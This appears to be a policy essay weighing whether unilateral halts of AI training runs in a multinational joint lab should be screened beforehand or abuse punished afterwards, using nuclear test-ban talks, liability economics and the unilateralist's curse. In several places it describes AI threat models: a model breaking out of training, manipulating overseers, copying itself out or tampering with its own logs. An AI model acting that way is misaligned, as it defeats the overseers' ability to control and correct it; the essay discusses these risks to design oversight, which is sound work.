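# Unilateral halts of AI training in a joint lab: screening them first or punishing abuse afterwards

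## What a unilateral halt is and when abuse of it can be checked

A joint lab is a project that several states jointly own and govern to build frontier AI, the most capable models that anyone can make at a given time. Such labs exist so far only in proposals. Their main work would be the training run, a long computation in which many thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's numerical parameters, or weights, until the model performs well. Researchers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computing power behind the top models grew by a factor of about 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

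A training run starts with pre-training, followed by post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model and add safety features. Danger can arise during either stage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a design for a US government project to build artificial general intelligence, gives the examples of an unfinished model that tries to break out of its training environment and one that has become persuasive enough to manipulate its overseers.

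A unilateral halt is a stop to a training run that one member can trigger without the others' agreement. It covers only the run. Stopping a run is technically uncomplicated, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, who expects the delay to come from the permissions around it. Operators end the computation, and because engineers save copies of the weights at intervals, they can usually resume from the last copy. It is less clear what a "pause" covers. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was then developing, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. The legal scholar Oren Perez writes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that OpenAI paused the internal activities that fell short of tighter security controls, while development went on. A lab may also be using an earlier copy of the model for its own research, and that copy keeps working when the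 run stops.

One reason to let a single member halt training is that a model that escaped control would endanger every member, including those that had opposed training it, and a vote may take too long to prevent the harm. A small partner with few votes also has more reason to join, and to contribute money or chips, if it can stop a run it thinks reckless. But a member could use the right to slow a rival or extract a concession while claiming to fear for safety.

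### A concrete case: kill switches for nine founders

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most useful design to work from because it includes a draft treaty and specific vote shares. It models the project on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global communications satellite network. The nine founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes are proportional to equity. The United States holds 52% and the other eight founders share 15%. Forethought reserves 10% for countries that agree not to train their own frontier models and offers the remaining 23% to later members, though companies that buy in get no vote.

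A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States can settle them alone, since the other members together hold only 48% of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Forethought's list of major decisions includes the choice of developer, the limits on the model's values, deployment, the release of weights and the enforcement of the project's agreements, but not halting a training run. Members would adopt a general safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy could set conditions for stopping a run. But a founder such as the Netherlands that wanted to stop a particular run by ordinary vote would need the support of the United States.

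The data centres are spread across the territory of several founders, with half of the capacity in the United States, and the leadership of every founder has access to their kill switches. Forethought's stated reason for the switches is to guard against American defection, such as a US seizure of the data centres once the project has built AGI, rather than safety. Forethought does not say outright that one founder may use the switches alone. That is an inference, with some support from the fact that Forethought requires two-thirds of the founders to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights but sets no such number for the switches.

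If the inference is right, the switches fit badly with the rest of the plan. The core idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. A switch that New Zealand could press alone would be a very large exception. Forethought presents all this as tentative work in progress that it does not plan to pursue.

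Screening means checking a halt before it takes effect, with the power to block it. Halts made with this kind of switch can't be screened, because the chips stop as soon as the leader presses it. A right to *request* a halt allows screening, because somebody has to act on the request. The members can decide what that person checks, or put the request to a vote. The vote can follow a green-light rule, where the halt goes ahead only if enough members vote for it, or a red-light rule, where it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it.

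Both arrangements exist for older machinery. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator. Perez notes that in California oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

A data centre's security rules may also determine whether a halt can in practice be checked before it takes effect. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes cutting the data centres off from outside networks. That would rule out a remote shutdown device, so even a presidential order would have to go through a designated person inside the project. In a joint lab set up this way, a foreign leader's kill switch would be an instruction to someone on site, who could delay or refuse it.

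### Warranted, mistaken and pretextual halts

A warranted halt stops a run that was dangerous. A mistaken halt is one that a member calls in good faith on a run that was not dangerous. A pretextual halt is one that a member calls for another purpose, with safety as the stated reason. Mistaken and pretextual halts are both unwarranted. A member with an ulterior motive might occasionally stop a run that turns out to be dangerous, and that halt counts here as warranted because the lab is better off for it.

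| Halt | Was the run dangerous? | Good faith? | Should a screen block it? | Should a sanction follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted | Yes | Normally | No | No |
| Mistaken | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pretextual | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An after-the-fact sanction is a penalty that the lab imposes on a member once a halt has taken effect and the lab has judged it abusive. Screening and sanctions differ when a halt is an honest mistake. Screeners look at evidence about the model, such as test results, logs and anything else the member submits. If the run looks safe, they can block the halt without judging why the member asked for it. (Whether they could tell a safe run from a dangerous one in time is a separate, harder question.) A fair sanction requires a finding about why the member called the halt, because a state that stopped a run in honest error used the right as intended.

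An intermediate test is whether the person had reasonable grounds. London's railway byelaws punish anyone who sets off an emergency system "without reasonable cause", and this requires no proof of malice. If a joint lab adopted that wording, its rule would cover careless mistakes as well as pretexts.

In Forethought's project, a sanction would presumably count as enforcing the agreements, and therefore as a major decision. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any sanction on itself, and six of the other founders together could not sanction anyone without American votes.

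### The timeline of a halt

A halt runs through four points:

1. **Trigger.** A member sees something that it takes for danger, or claims to, and calls the halt.
2. **Effect.** The computation stops.
3. **Review.** Others examine the evidence and decide whether the halt was justified.
4. **Restart.** Somebody with the authority to do so resumes the run, or ends it for good.

Screening takes place after someone triggers a halt and before the halt takes effect, so a dangerous run continues until screening ends. A sanction for abuse can come only after a review. By then the lab has already lost the training time, and the review may not reach a finding until long after training restarts.

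A lab can also check abuse at restart, by letting every halt take effect at once but requiring confirmation for it to last. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes roughly this. Any member of the technical staff could stop a run immediately. A justification report might go to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams within the hour, and any credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would then decide whether to resume. This would limit the damage from a pretextual halt to hours of delay, without anyone having to prove a motive.

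Forethought has no rule for restarting a halted run. If its encryption rule also covered the saved copies of an unfinished run, six founders would have to agree to resume it, and any four could keep it stopped.

Perez describes proposals for chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. If a joint lab required every member to approve renewal, any one of them could halt a run by doing nothing, and there would be no request to screen.

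### Who may call a pause in other proposals

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the power to the most people. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt alone, and so could the President. Both would go through a single point of contact, a post that senior staff would hold in rotation. Whoever held it would stay away from the model so that the model could not sway them. Hastings-Woodhouse also considers screening, with staff submitting pause requests for quick review, because an insider might sabotage the project under the guise of a safety concern. But review might be too slow, since on some speculative accounts an AI system could improve itself out of human control within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore regards immediate authority for all staff as the most risk-averse policy, with senior sign-off for any pause longer than an hour.

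The same design has planned checkpoints before and after pre-training and before internal use. At each one, the technical teams must argue to the board that it is safe to continue. Continuing requires a supermajority, so a minority of the board can block it.

All of this applies to a project under one government. Such a project can dismiss an employee who abuses the pause, but a joint lab has no comparable power over a member state that hosts data centres.

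Under other proposals, no one decides when to call a halt. Al Ramiah and colleagues would trigger it at a set amount of computation, enforced through chips and licences, with an expert panel revising the limit as training becomes more efficient. They mention 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals have used. A fixed threshold gives a state no discretion to abuse at the moment of the halt, though the state could still put pressure on the panel. But computation is only an indirect proxy for danger, as Al Ramiah and colleagues accept, and a dangerous run below the limit would continue.

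In Mint's opinion piece *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose ending production of chips that can train frontier models, while allowing internationally governed "scientific preserves" for such chips. A separate note in Forethought's series describes a plan in which the United States pauses frontier development for one month once AI crosses set capability thresholds, while it convenes other nations to draft treaties.

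Of these devices, only Forethought's kill switches might let a single state stop a joint run, and the text does not specify whether they would.

### What existing law settles

People may fail to press a stop button when it is needed, or press it without cause, and Perez illustrates both failures with the escalator. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of one in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause can throw riders off their feet, and the remedy is a fine afterwards, if the person responsible can be found.

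Measures to prevent abuse of a stop button can also keep people from using it in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. A joint lab would know which member had called a halt, but the hazard would be less obvious than on an escalator, where any bystander can see it.

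AI law has barely begun to address either problem. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international texts, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. None of the international texts does. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Three provide a way to stop a system in operation, and the other four apply to a service or its use.

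The rules for halting training runs are weaker still. Commitments to halt development appear in voluntary documents. OpenAI, for example, promises to "halt further development" at its Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the company itself judges whether it has crossed that threshold. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run and to state in advance when they would do so, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined incident, but it is written for systems in use. The US government used export controls when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

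Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded independently. In about 80% nobody stopped the system. A stop had been possible in 632 cases, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. These were mostly harms such as deepfakes and fraud, and for physical and agentic systems the missing element was usually technical, so the figures are only loosely relevant to training runs. But they suggest that a means of stopping a system often exists before anyone has settled who may use it.

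As of December 2026, after an autumn of diplomacy, no right to halt a joint training run was publicly known to be in force or under negotiation, though governments could be discussing one in private. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). In November the two presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement recorded the agreement, and Donald Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The same month, countries extended UN talks on autonomous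 weapons by two years without committing to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

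## The case for screening a halt before it takes effect

No joint lab exists to learn from, so the closest comparison is a debate among governments over nuclear test inspections. Between 1994 and 1996, negotiators in Geneva drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. A state that suspects another of a secret test can ask for an on-site inspection, in which an international team searches the area. The negotiators disagreed about whether an inspection should go ahead by default or need other states' approval first.

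Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) gives the fullest account. She reported on the talks from Geneva and had earlier campaigned at Greenpeace for a test ban. The United States wanted a red-light rule for the treaty's Executive Council, and Britain and France leaned the same way. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel wanted a green-light rule, usually requiring approval by two-thirds of its members.

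### What the supporters of prior approval feared

China, India, Pakistan and Israel saw inspections as a last resort, for use only when compulsory consultation had failed to clear up the suspicion. China proposed up to three days of consultation and then up to three weeks of consideration and preparation. Israel wanted ten days to pass before a request could reach the council, and it wanted the treaty's technical staff, rather than individual states, to have the main right to request inspections. Russia would have given the council seven days, but it too regarded inspections as an exception for serious cases.

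Some states in the test-ban talks feared that inspections would be used to harass them politically and spy on their military sites, according to *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report by ACRONYM, the group of British organisations for which Johnson covered the talks. Israel expected hostile neighbours to demand frequent inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona. China and Pakistan said they had already been victims of false American intelligence, and Pakistan's foreign minister spoke of his country's "historical experience of undue harassment". Johnson's *The CTBT and the 1997 NPT PrepCom* (1996), written during the talks, adds that in the first half of 1996 American media accused India, China, Pakistan and Russia in turn of suspicious nuclear activity or other treaty violations. The stories reportedly came from US intelligence, and nobody corroborated them in public.

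Only a few states owned the satellites and listening equipment behind such claims. China argued that most members would therefore be in a very unequal position if an accuser could use that equipment to trigger an inspection. Once inspectors have seen a military secret, a ruling months later that the request was baseless would not make it secret again. If the council wants to test the accuser's evidence, it has to do so before the inspection team sets out.

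The fear of harassment carries over to a joint lab better than the fear of spying, because members would own the model in common and a halt reveals little. The member that calls a halt may rely on secret intelligence or on tests by its own experts, and the others would lose training time on its word. Losing time does less permanent damage than leaking a secret, because the lab can resume the run, but it can't recover the time an outside competitor has gained.

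We don't know how often states would have abused an unscreened right to inspections. The treaty had still not entered into force when Johnson published her history in 2009. A state that planned to cheat would also have wanted inspections to need prior approval, and US officials suspected this motive behind some Russian proposals on access to sensitive sites. In a joint lab, the members most in favor of screening might likewise include those least willing to stop a dangerous run.

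Attitudes to screening also depended on who expected to be inspected. In the earlier talks on a chemical weapons ban, the United States proposed in 1984 that inspectors could go "anytime, anywhere". When Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that the Soviet Union would agree, Washington retreated, and by July 1991 it was proposing a much slower procedure. Johnson reports two compatible explanations. The original offer may have been a pose to embarrass Moscow, and American defence and intelligence agencies and chemical companies became more involved once a treaty looked achievable. The United States liked the unscreened right less once it might be inspected itself. In Forethought's project it would again be subject to such a right, as the member with the most votes and computing capacity.

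### Shavell's four factors

A more general argument for prior checks comes from the economics of accidents. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares two ways of controlling risky activities. Under liability, people act as they see fit and pay afterwards for the harm they cause. Under regulation, an authority constrains them in advance. Screening is the counterpart of regulation, and an after-the-fact sanction is the counterpart of liability. Shavell identifies four factors that determine which is better:

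1. **Knowledge.** Regulation suffers if the authority knows less about the risk than the people who take it.
2. **Ability to pay.** Liability loses force if the party at fault can't pay for all of the harm.
3. **Escape.** Liability also loses force if the party at fault may never face a claim.
4. **Administrative costs.** Regulation costs money whether or not anything goes wrong, while liability mostly costs money after harm.

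Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analyzes the first three and finds that either method can be better.

Shavell's argument about ability to pay favours screening halts. He has in mind parties without enough money to cover the harm they cause. States have the money, but a joint lab cannot force them to pay, so the effect on incentives is the same. In Forethought's project, the eight smaller founders hold, on average, just under 2% of the equity each. If the lab could reliably collect a penalty only by taking a founder's stake, a long halt could easily cost the others more than that stake is worth. The United States has a bigger stake to lose, but its votes would block the sanction.

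The difficulty of proving bad faith also favours screening. A lab that punishes only bad faith has to prove it, and a government that wants to slow a run can nearly always point to some worrying test result. The penalty deters a pretextual halt only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of proving bad faith is larger than the member's gain. If the lab could prove one pretext in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten times the gain. A small stake weakens deterrence further. A founder that risks a 2% stake, with one chance in ten of losing it, expects to lose 0.2% of the project's value, so it will go ahead if it expects to gain more than that from the delay.

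A screen avoids both problems because it needs neither a payment nor a finding about motive. If the screeners block the halt, the member gains nothing by asking for it.

It is less clear whether the screeners or the member calling the halt would be better informed. The lab's own staff have the logs and test results, so the screeners should usually know at least as much as the member about the state of the model. But the member may know something they don't, such as that a foreign agency has bribed an engineer. Sanctions are cheaper to administer, since screening would require a panel on call at all hours for something that might happen once a year.

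In the 1983 working-paper version of the article, Shavell concludes that society should control ordinary accident risks mainly through liability, and should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. In a joint lab the hazardous activity is the training run, and a halt is one way to constrain it. Shavell's conclusion therefore supports making the lab justify *continuing* a run, as at Hastings-Woodhouse's planned checkpoints, at least as much as making a member justify stopping one. The argument for screening halts has to rest instead on cases where nobody can collect a penalty or prove a member's motive for halting.

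### The unilateralist's curse

There would be too many halts even if no member ever abused the right to call one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any agent can take some step alone and all of them care only about the common good. If each acts on its own judgment, the group takes the step more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

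In their 2013 working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the one with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead, and the result affects everyone. The curse also applies when any one agent can block something that requires everyone's cooperation. In their example from Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. A unilateral halt blocks training in the same way, so the lab's most alarmed member decides whether training continues.

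Their model is short. Let V* be the true value of taking the step, which for a halt is the value of stopping the run. Each of N agents sees V* plus a random error with cumulative distribution F, and acts if the result is above zero. When V* is negative, so that nobody should act, one agent wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). At least one of the N does so with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

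If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V* is −1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is about 50% with four agents and 79% with nine.

Now take a joint lab with nine members and a run that is in fact safe. Suppose that at a given checkpoint each member has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the run is dangerous. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^9, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one needless halt is about 17%. With three such checkpoints it rises to 42%. Every member here is right 98% of the time, and all of the halts are honest. (The 2% is only for illustration, since there is no track record of governments judging unfinished models.)

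The calculation assumes that the members' errors are independent. If all nine relied on the same test and always erred together, the chance of a needless halt would be 2%, the same as for one member. Now suppose a shared test gives everyone a false alarm at 1% of checkpoints, and each member otherwise has its own 1% chance of error. Each member still raises a false alarm about 2% of the time, but the chance of a needless halt is about 10%. Members of a real joint lab would read the same reports, and five of Forethought's nine founders already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, so with a 2% error rate the chance of a needless halt is probably below 17%.

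If a screen required just one other member to agree to a halt, and members' errors were independent, the chance of a needless halt would fall from 17% to about 1.3%. The same rule would block some warranted halts. The table also includes a dangerous run in which each member has, say, a 30% chance of noticing the danger.

| Members who must favour the halt | Chance of halting a safe run (2% false alarms each) | Chance of halting a dangerous run (30% detection each) |
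|---|---|---|
| Any one | 17% | 96% |
| Any two | 1.3% | 80% |
| Five of nine | Less than one in a million | 10% |

The last column makes screening look worse than it would be, because it assumes each member votes on its own first impression. In a real screen, the member that noticed the danger would show the others its evidence, and some would change their minds. But the table shows that requiring one supporter captures nearly all of the benefit, while requiring a majority could be very dangerous if the members are slow to be convinced. Voting doesn't help when a faulty test that every member trusts raises a false alarm, because the test alarms the voters too. To catch that error, the screeners would have to run a different test.

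Members could in principle correct for the curse on their own. A member's decision to halt only matters if the other eight would have let the run continue, so before acting it should ask how likely it is to be right given that all of them disagree. In one version of the working paper's model, agents in a group of four should act only if their estimate exceeds 1, a full standard deviation of error, instead of zero. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could do this reliably. They suggest handing the decision to the group or to one member, and note that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, although the group would be stuck with that person's mistakes. This is encouraging for screening, since it means that a single duty officer with the power to refuse a request would remove much of the excess without a vote.

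It is less clear how much the excess halts matter. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder for steps people can undo. A halt can be undone, but letting a dangerous run continue may not be. They also concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle of conformity, under which people should hold back from acting alone. A critic emphasizes this concession in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. So the model is good evidence that nine independent triggers would produce too many halts, but it provides little evidence about whether the extra halts would do much harm. They might not if most lasted a few hours.

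### Honest mistakes and fresh evidence

A sanction can't deter the needless halts in the nine-member example unless the lab punishes members for being wrong, which would also make them hesitate to halt over real dangers. A screen could prevent many of the needless halts, for example by finding that a test was misconfigured.

Screening also records the evidence while it is fresh. The member has to give its reasons before the halt, when the engineers who ran the tests are available and the model is still in the state that caused the alarm. A tribunal that meets six months later would have to rely on records and memories, and by then the member could have found better reasons than the ones it acted on. The test ban treaty similarly requires an accuser to state in its request what information the request is based on.

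This second advantage is smaller than it looks. A lab that doesn't screen halts could still demand a written justification at the moment of the halt, much as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests asking for one within the hour. Screening adds a reason to be forthcoming, because a member has to persuade somebody before its halt takes effect. But a government protecting a secret source may drop a warranted halt rather than explain it.

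The negotiators in Geneva had the same problem with secret intelligence, and one idea they rejected might suit a joint lab. Following a French proposal, Australia suggested that an inspection request based on data from the treaty's shared monitoring network should go ahead unless two-thirds of the council voted against it. A request based solely on a state's own intelligence would need two-thirds in favour. A lab could likewise let a halt based on its own test results take effect unless the members object, and require a vote to approve the halt when only one government can see the evidence.

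### The objection from delay

The main objection to screening is that it takes time. In 1996 the United States argued that a vote before every inspection for a suspected nuclear test would lead to politicking and give a violator time to destroy vital evidence. Some of that evidence would disappear on its own, because xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can leak from an underground explosion, is gone after about two weeks. Pakistan replied that a state could hide a test well enough to leave almost no gas or aftershocks to find, so inspecting quickly would gain little.

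The negotiators kept the requirement that 30 of the council's 51 members approve an inspection, but limited delay by requiring inspectors to arrive within a week of the request. To help meet that deadline, the treaty's director-general starts processing a request as soon as it comes in, while the council is still considering it.

A week is far too long to wait to halt a training run if, as Hastings-Woodhouse fears, a model could slip out of control within hours or minutes. The harm from delay also differs, because a late halt may fail to prevent a disaster, while a late inspection loses evidence of an explosion that has already happened. Shorter deadlines help, but they must leave screeners enough time to reach a sound judgment.

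The better reply is to put interim limits on the run while the request is being screened. As soon as a member requests a halt, the operators could save a copy of the weights, cut any remaining outside connections, take away the model's tools, stop staff from using recent copies and hold off the next stage of training. The computation would continue, so the lab would lose very little if the request turned out to be mistaken or made on a pretext. OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra in August 2026 was similar. Limits like these suit a model that is trying to break out or to manipulate its overseers.

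Interim limits on the model work best in pre-training, when it does little except predict text and hardly needs tools or conversations with staff. Later stages are harder, because the training may consist of the model using tools. Taking the tools away would then effectively stop the run, and a member could cause that just by filing a request. The lab would have to choose between limits that any member can abuse and limits too weak to contain the model. If the model had already copied itself elsewhere, neither limits nor a full halt would help.

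A deadline also needs a default outcome, and here a joint lab should probably depart from the test ban treaty. The treaty requires 30 council votes for an inspection, so a state that wants to prevent one only has to keep enough members from voting for it. The lab could instead stop the run unless the screeners refuse the request by the deadline. Members that wanted the run to continue would then gain nothing by dragging out the screening.

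## The case for letting a halt take effect and punishing abuse afterwards

Even a screen with a short deadline lets a dangerous run continue while the screeners decide. The governments that opposed prior approval of nuclear test inspections had a similar worry about delay. They knew some states might abuse an easier right to inspections, but they preferred to penalise the abusers rather than make everyone wait.

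### What the United States and its allies argued in 1996

The United States and most Western delegations feared that a vote before an inspection would cause delay, because some of the evidence fades quickly. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a progress report on the talks, gives the half-lives of the most revealing gases as five days for xenon-133, nine hours for xenon-135 and 35 days for argon-37. After the full three weeks that China's timetable allowed before an inspection, only about 5% of the xenon-133, practically none of the xenon-135 and about two-thirds of the argon-37 would be left. A violator could also use the time to clear away debris or erase traces of specially built roads.

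The American remedy was to split the inspection into two phases. The first would collect the evidence that fades, and would go ahead automatically unless the council voted to stop it. The second, more intrusive phase could then need approval. Britain wanted the treaty's technical staff to do the checking, with no vote at either stage. An inspection would start automatically once the staff thought there was enough evidence to investigate, and they would decide when to go further. Quick access also had support outside the West, as Iran's draft treaty let the first phase go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted against it.

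The United States relied mainly on the threat of consequences to prevent abuse. A state that demanded an inspection would have to weigh the risk that others would judge its request frivolous or abusive. Johnson reports that the Americans argued that "if states parties act responsibly", the number and cost of inspections would stay manageable. Supporters of short-notice inspections also compared them to random drug tests for athletes, because a state that could be inspected at any time would be less likely to cheat. Similarly, if any member of a joint lab could stop a run at once, the lab's managers might have a reason to settle members' worries before starting the next stage of training.

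Holum (1996), in *Statement to the Conference on Disarmament*, said as head of the US arms control agency that Washington would have preferred stronger measures, especially in how the council decides on inspections. He pointed out that under the chemical weapons treaty, finished four years earlier, the equivalent of a quarter of the council could authorise an inspection. The draft treaty required a simple majority, or 26 of 51 members. China refused to sign unless the number went up, and within weeks the United States accepted 30 because it did not want China to walk away as India had. The final rule therefore reflects the negotiators' need for China's signature, and is poor evidence that they thought needless inspections were worse than late ones.

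### What one member may know

A member may have evidence that it can't explain in time or can't share at all. Suppose its intelligence service has intercepted messages suggesting that a thief is already copying the weights. Explaining this to eight other governments could expose the source, and one of those governments might be behind the theft.

The test-ban negotiators looked for a way to check national intelligence first. South Africa proposed that a state relying on it should give the raw data to the treaty's technical staff to evaluate. ACRONYM thought the United States and Russia might refuse. It also predicted that a state with no support from the shared monitoring network, and with sources too sensitive to reveal, would probably fail to persuade the council. If so, a screen would tend to reject halts based on secret evidence whether or not the danger was real.

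Shared monitoring can also miss things. The United States repeatedly cited Iraq as an example, because Saddam Hussein had evaded international inspections before his advanced nuclear programme came to light in 1991. A joint lab's standard tests could similarly miss a danger that one member's own experts had found.

Review after a halt gives the member more time, so it can spend a few days removing details that identify a source, or show the material to two or three reviewers whom all the members trust. This advantage concerns knowledge, which supports letting members act first more than any of the other three factors that Shavell uses to compare prior regulation with later liability.

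However, a member could claim a secret source for every halt it called on a pretext. The lab would probably need a rule that reviewers judging a halt must disregard evidence the member never shows to any of them. A few honest members would then take a penalty to protect their spies. That seems acceptable if they otherwise could not have stopped the run at all.

### Who would sit on the screen

The members that vote on a halt request also own the model, and they stand to gain money and influence from finishing it. In Forethought's project, a simple-majority screen would let the United States, with its 52% of the votes, keep any run going over everyone else's objections. A red-light rule requiring two-thirds of the votes to block a halt would be a much better protection. The United States would then need nearly 15 more percentage points, so unless it could win over later members, it would need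 about all the votes the other eight founders hold together.

The test-ban talks give some reason to take this problem seriously. According to Johnson, all five recognised nuclear powers, along with India, Israel and Pakistan, wanted permanent seats on the council that might one day judge them. The final formula for allocating seats avoided the word "permanent" but guaranteed likely targets continuous membership. Many states also opposed giving the UN Security Council a formal role in enforcing the treaty, because its permanent members could veto action against themselves or their allies.

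A lab could appoint independent experts as screeners, but the members would still choose and pay them. Reviewers who judge a halt afterwards have the same interests, and because they have just lost training time, they may be too quick to call an honest halt abusive. This is a drawback of punishing abuse afterwards, but the unfair punishment comes after the run has stopped, whereas a biased screener can let a dangerous run continue.

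### Restarting a run and recovering a model

The lab can restart a halted run, but it can't recall a model that has copied itself to outside computers or get back stolen weights. This is probably the most important argument for letting a halt take effect first.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the case in its most extreme form in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the building of AI much smarter than humans. They think humanity could probably survive the harm people do with AI as a tool, such as cyberattacks or economic destabilisation, but that nobody could correct the mistake of building a system able to disempower people permanently. They also expect the hardest problems of control to appear only at capability levels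 where humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, screeners who wrongly refuse a halt may not get a chance to correct their decision.

In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. The argument for quick halts holds even if the chance is small, as long as the harm would be permanent and a halt would do much less harm. Scher and colleagues mention joint development as one way to reduce the danger, but they consider a ban the only acceptable one.

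A halt also leaves evidence for judging whether it was justified. Reviewers can examine the saved copy of the model, which is close to the state that caused the alarm, and the run's chips and engineers are available for the review. If screeners wrongly refuse a halt, their mistake may not become clear until a disaster happens.

This advantage is only partial, because operators can save a copy without stopping the run. It matters most when the model might be interfering with its own logs, or when testing it properly would take so many chips that training would have to wait. The examination also can't always show whether a halt was justified. If a member stops every run that has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, nineteen out of twenty of those runs would have finished safely, yet each halt may have been sensible. Reviewers would have to judge a halt by what the member reasonably believed at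 the time, and ignore the fact that nothing went wrong.

### Acting first and answering later

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 51 of the UN Charter. A state under armed attack may defend itself at once, without anyone's permission, since it could lose the war before the Security Council met to vote. It must immediately report its actions to the Council, and it may continue only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace.

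A reporting requirement also provides evidence about motive. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state's failure to report could indicate that it did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. Under a similar rule, a member of a joint lab could stop a run on evidence of a danger that the charter defines, report its reasons within an hour, and keep the run stopped until the board acted. If it sent no report, reviewers could treat that as a sign that the halt was made on a pretext.

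MIRI's draft AI treaty would also let an emergency change take effect before it is approved. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring above 10^22, and an executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern it by unanimous decision. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the director-general of the treaty's technical body could change the key thresholds in an emergency for up to thirty days without the council's approval. The technical body could also pause a monitored run if its findings were alarming.

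MIRI would also let states use force first and face review afterwards. In an emergency, a state with credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence could launch a cyber or military attack on the facility. It would have to state its reasons publicly and stop once the activity stopped. The council would then review whether the attack had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. But the council must approve challenge inspections, so in an emergency a state could apparently attack a site more freely than it could inspect one. This makes sense if the drafters saw an inspection as a way to settle a doubt and an attack as the last chance to prevent a catastrophe.

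The threshold power is a useful but imperfect model for a joint lab. It belongs to an official, who has less reason to abuse it than a competing government would. Members of the council can also veto the technical body's decisions, so an emergency change might not last the full thirty days if Washington or Beijing objected.

#### Breaking the rule openly

Under the legal scholar Oren Gross's extra-legal measures model, officials may break the law when they believe a grave threat requires it, provided they openly admit what they did. Their unilateral act remains illegal, and the public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify it or hold the officials responsible.

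Gross argues that emergency powers tend to spread once they are part of the law. Israeli governments first used their power to issue emergency regulations mainly for security, but from 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and on monetary questions. A right to halt training could likewise become an ordinary bargaining tool. Under Gross's principle, a joint lab's charter would forbid unilateral halts. A member convinced that a run was dangerous would stop it anyway, admit the breach and accept the others' judgment.

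A state that hosts a joint lab's data centre can cut off its power regardless of the charter, and its leaders probably will if they think disaster is hours away. Rules that allow a halt and punish abuse afterwards give the lab a procedure for dealing with this, which rules that covered only screening would not.

The drawback is that only states with some physical control over the chips can break the rule. In Forethought's project, that would favour the United States, which hosts half of the capacity, over a founder with no data centre. An honest government might also hesitate to break the rule if doing so would certainly breach the treaty and it could only hope to be forgiven. Each breach the members forgave would make the next one easier.

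#### Paying for the exception

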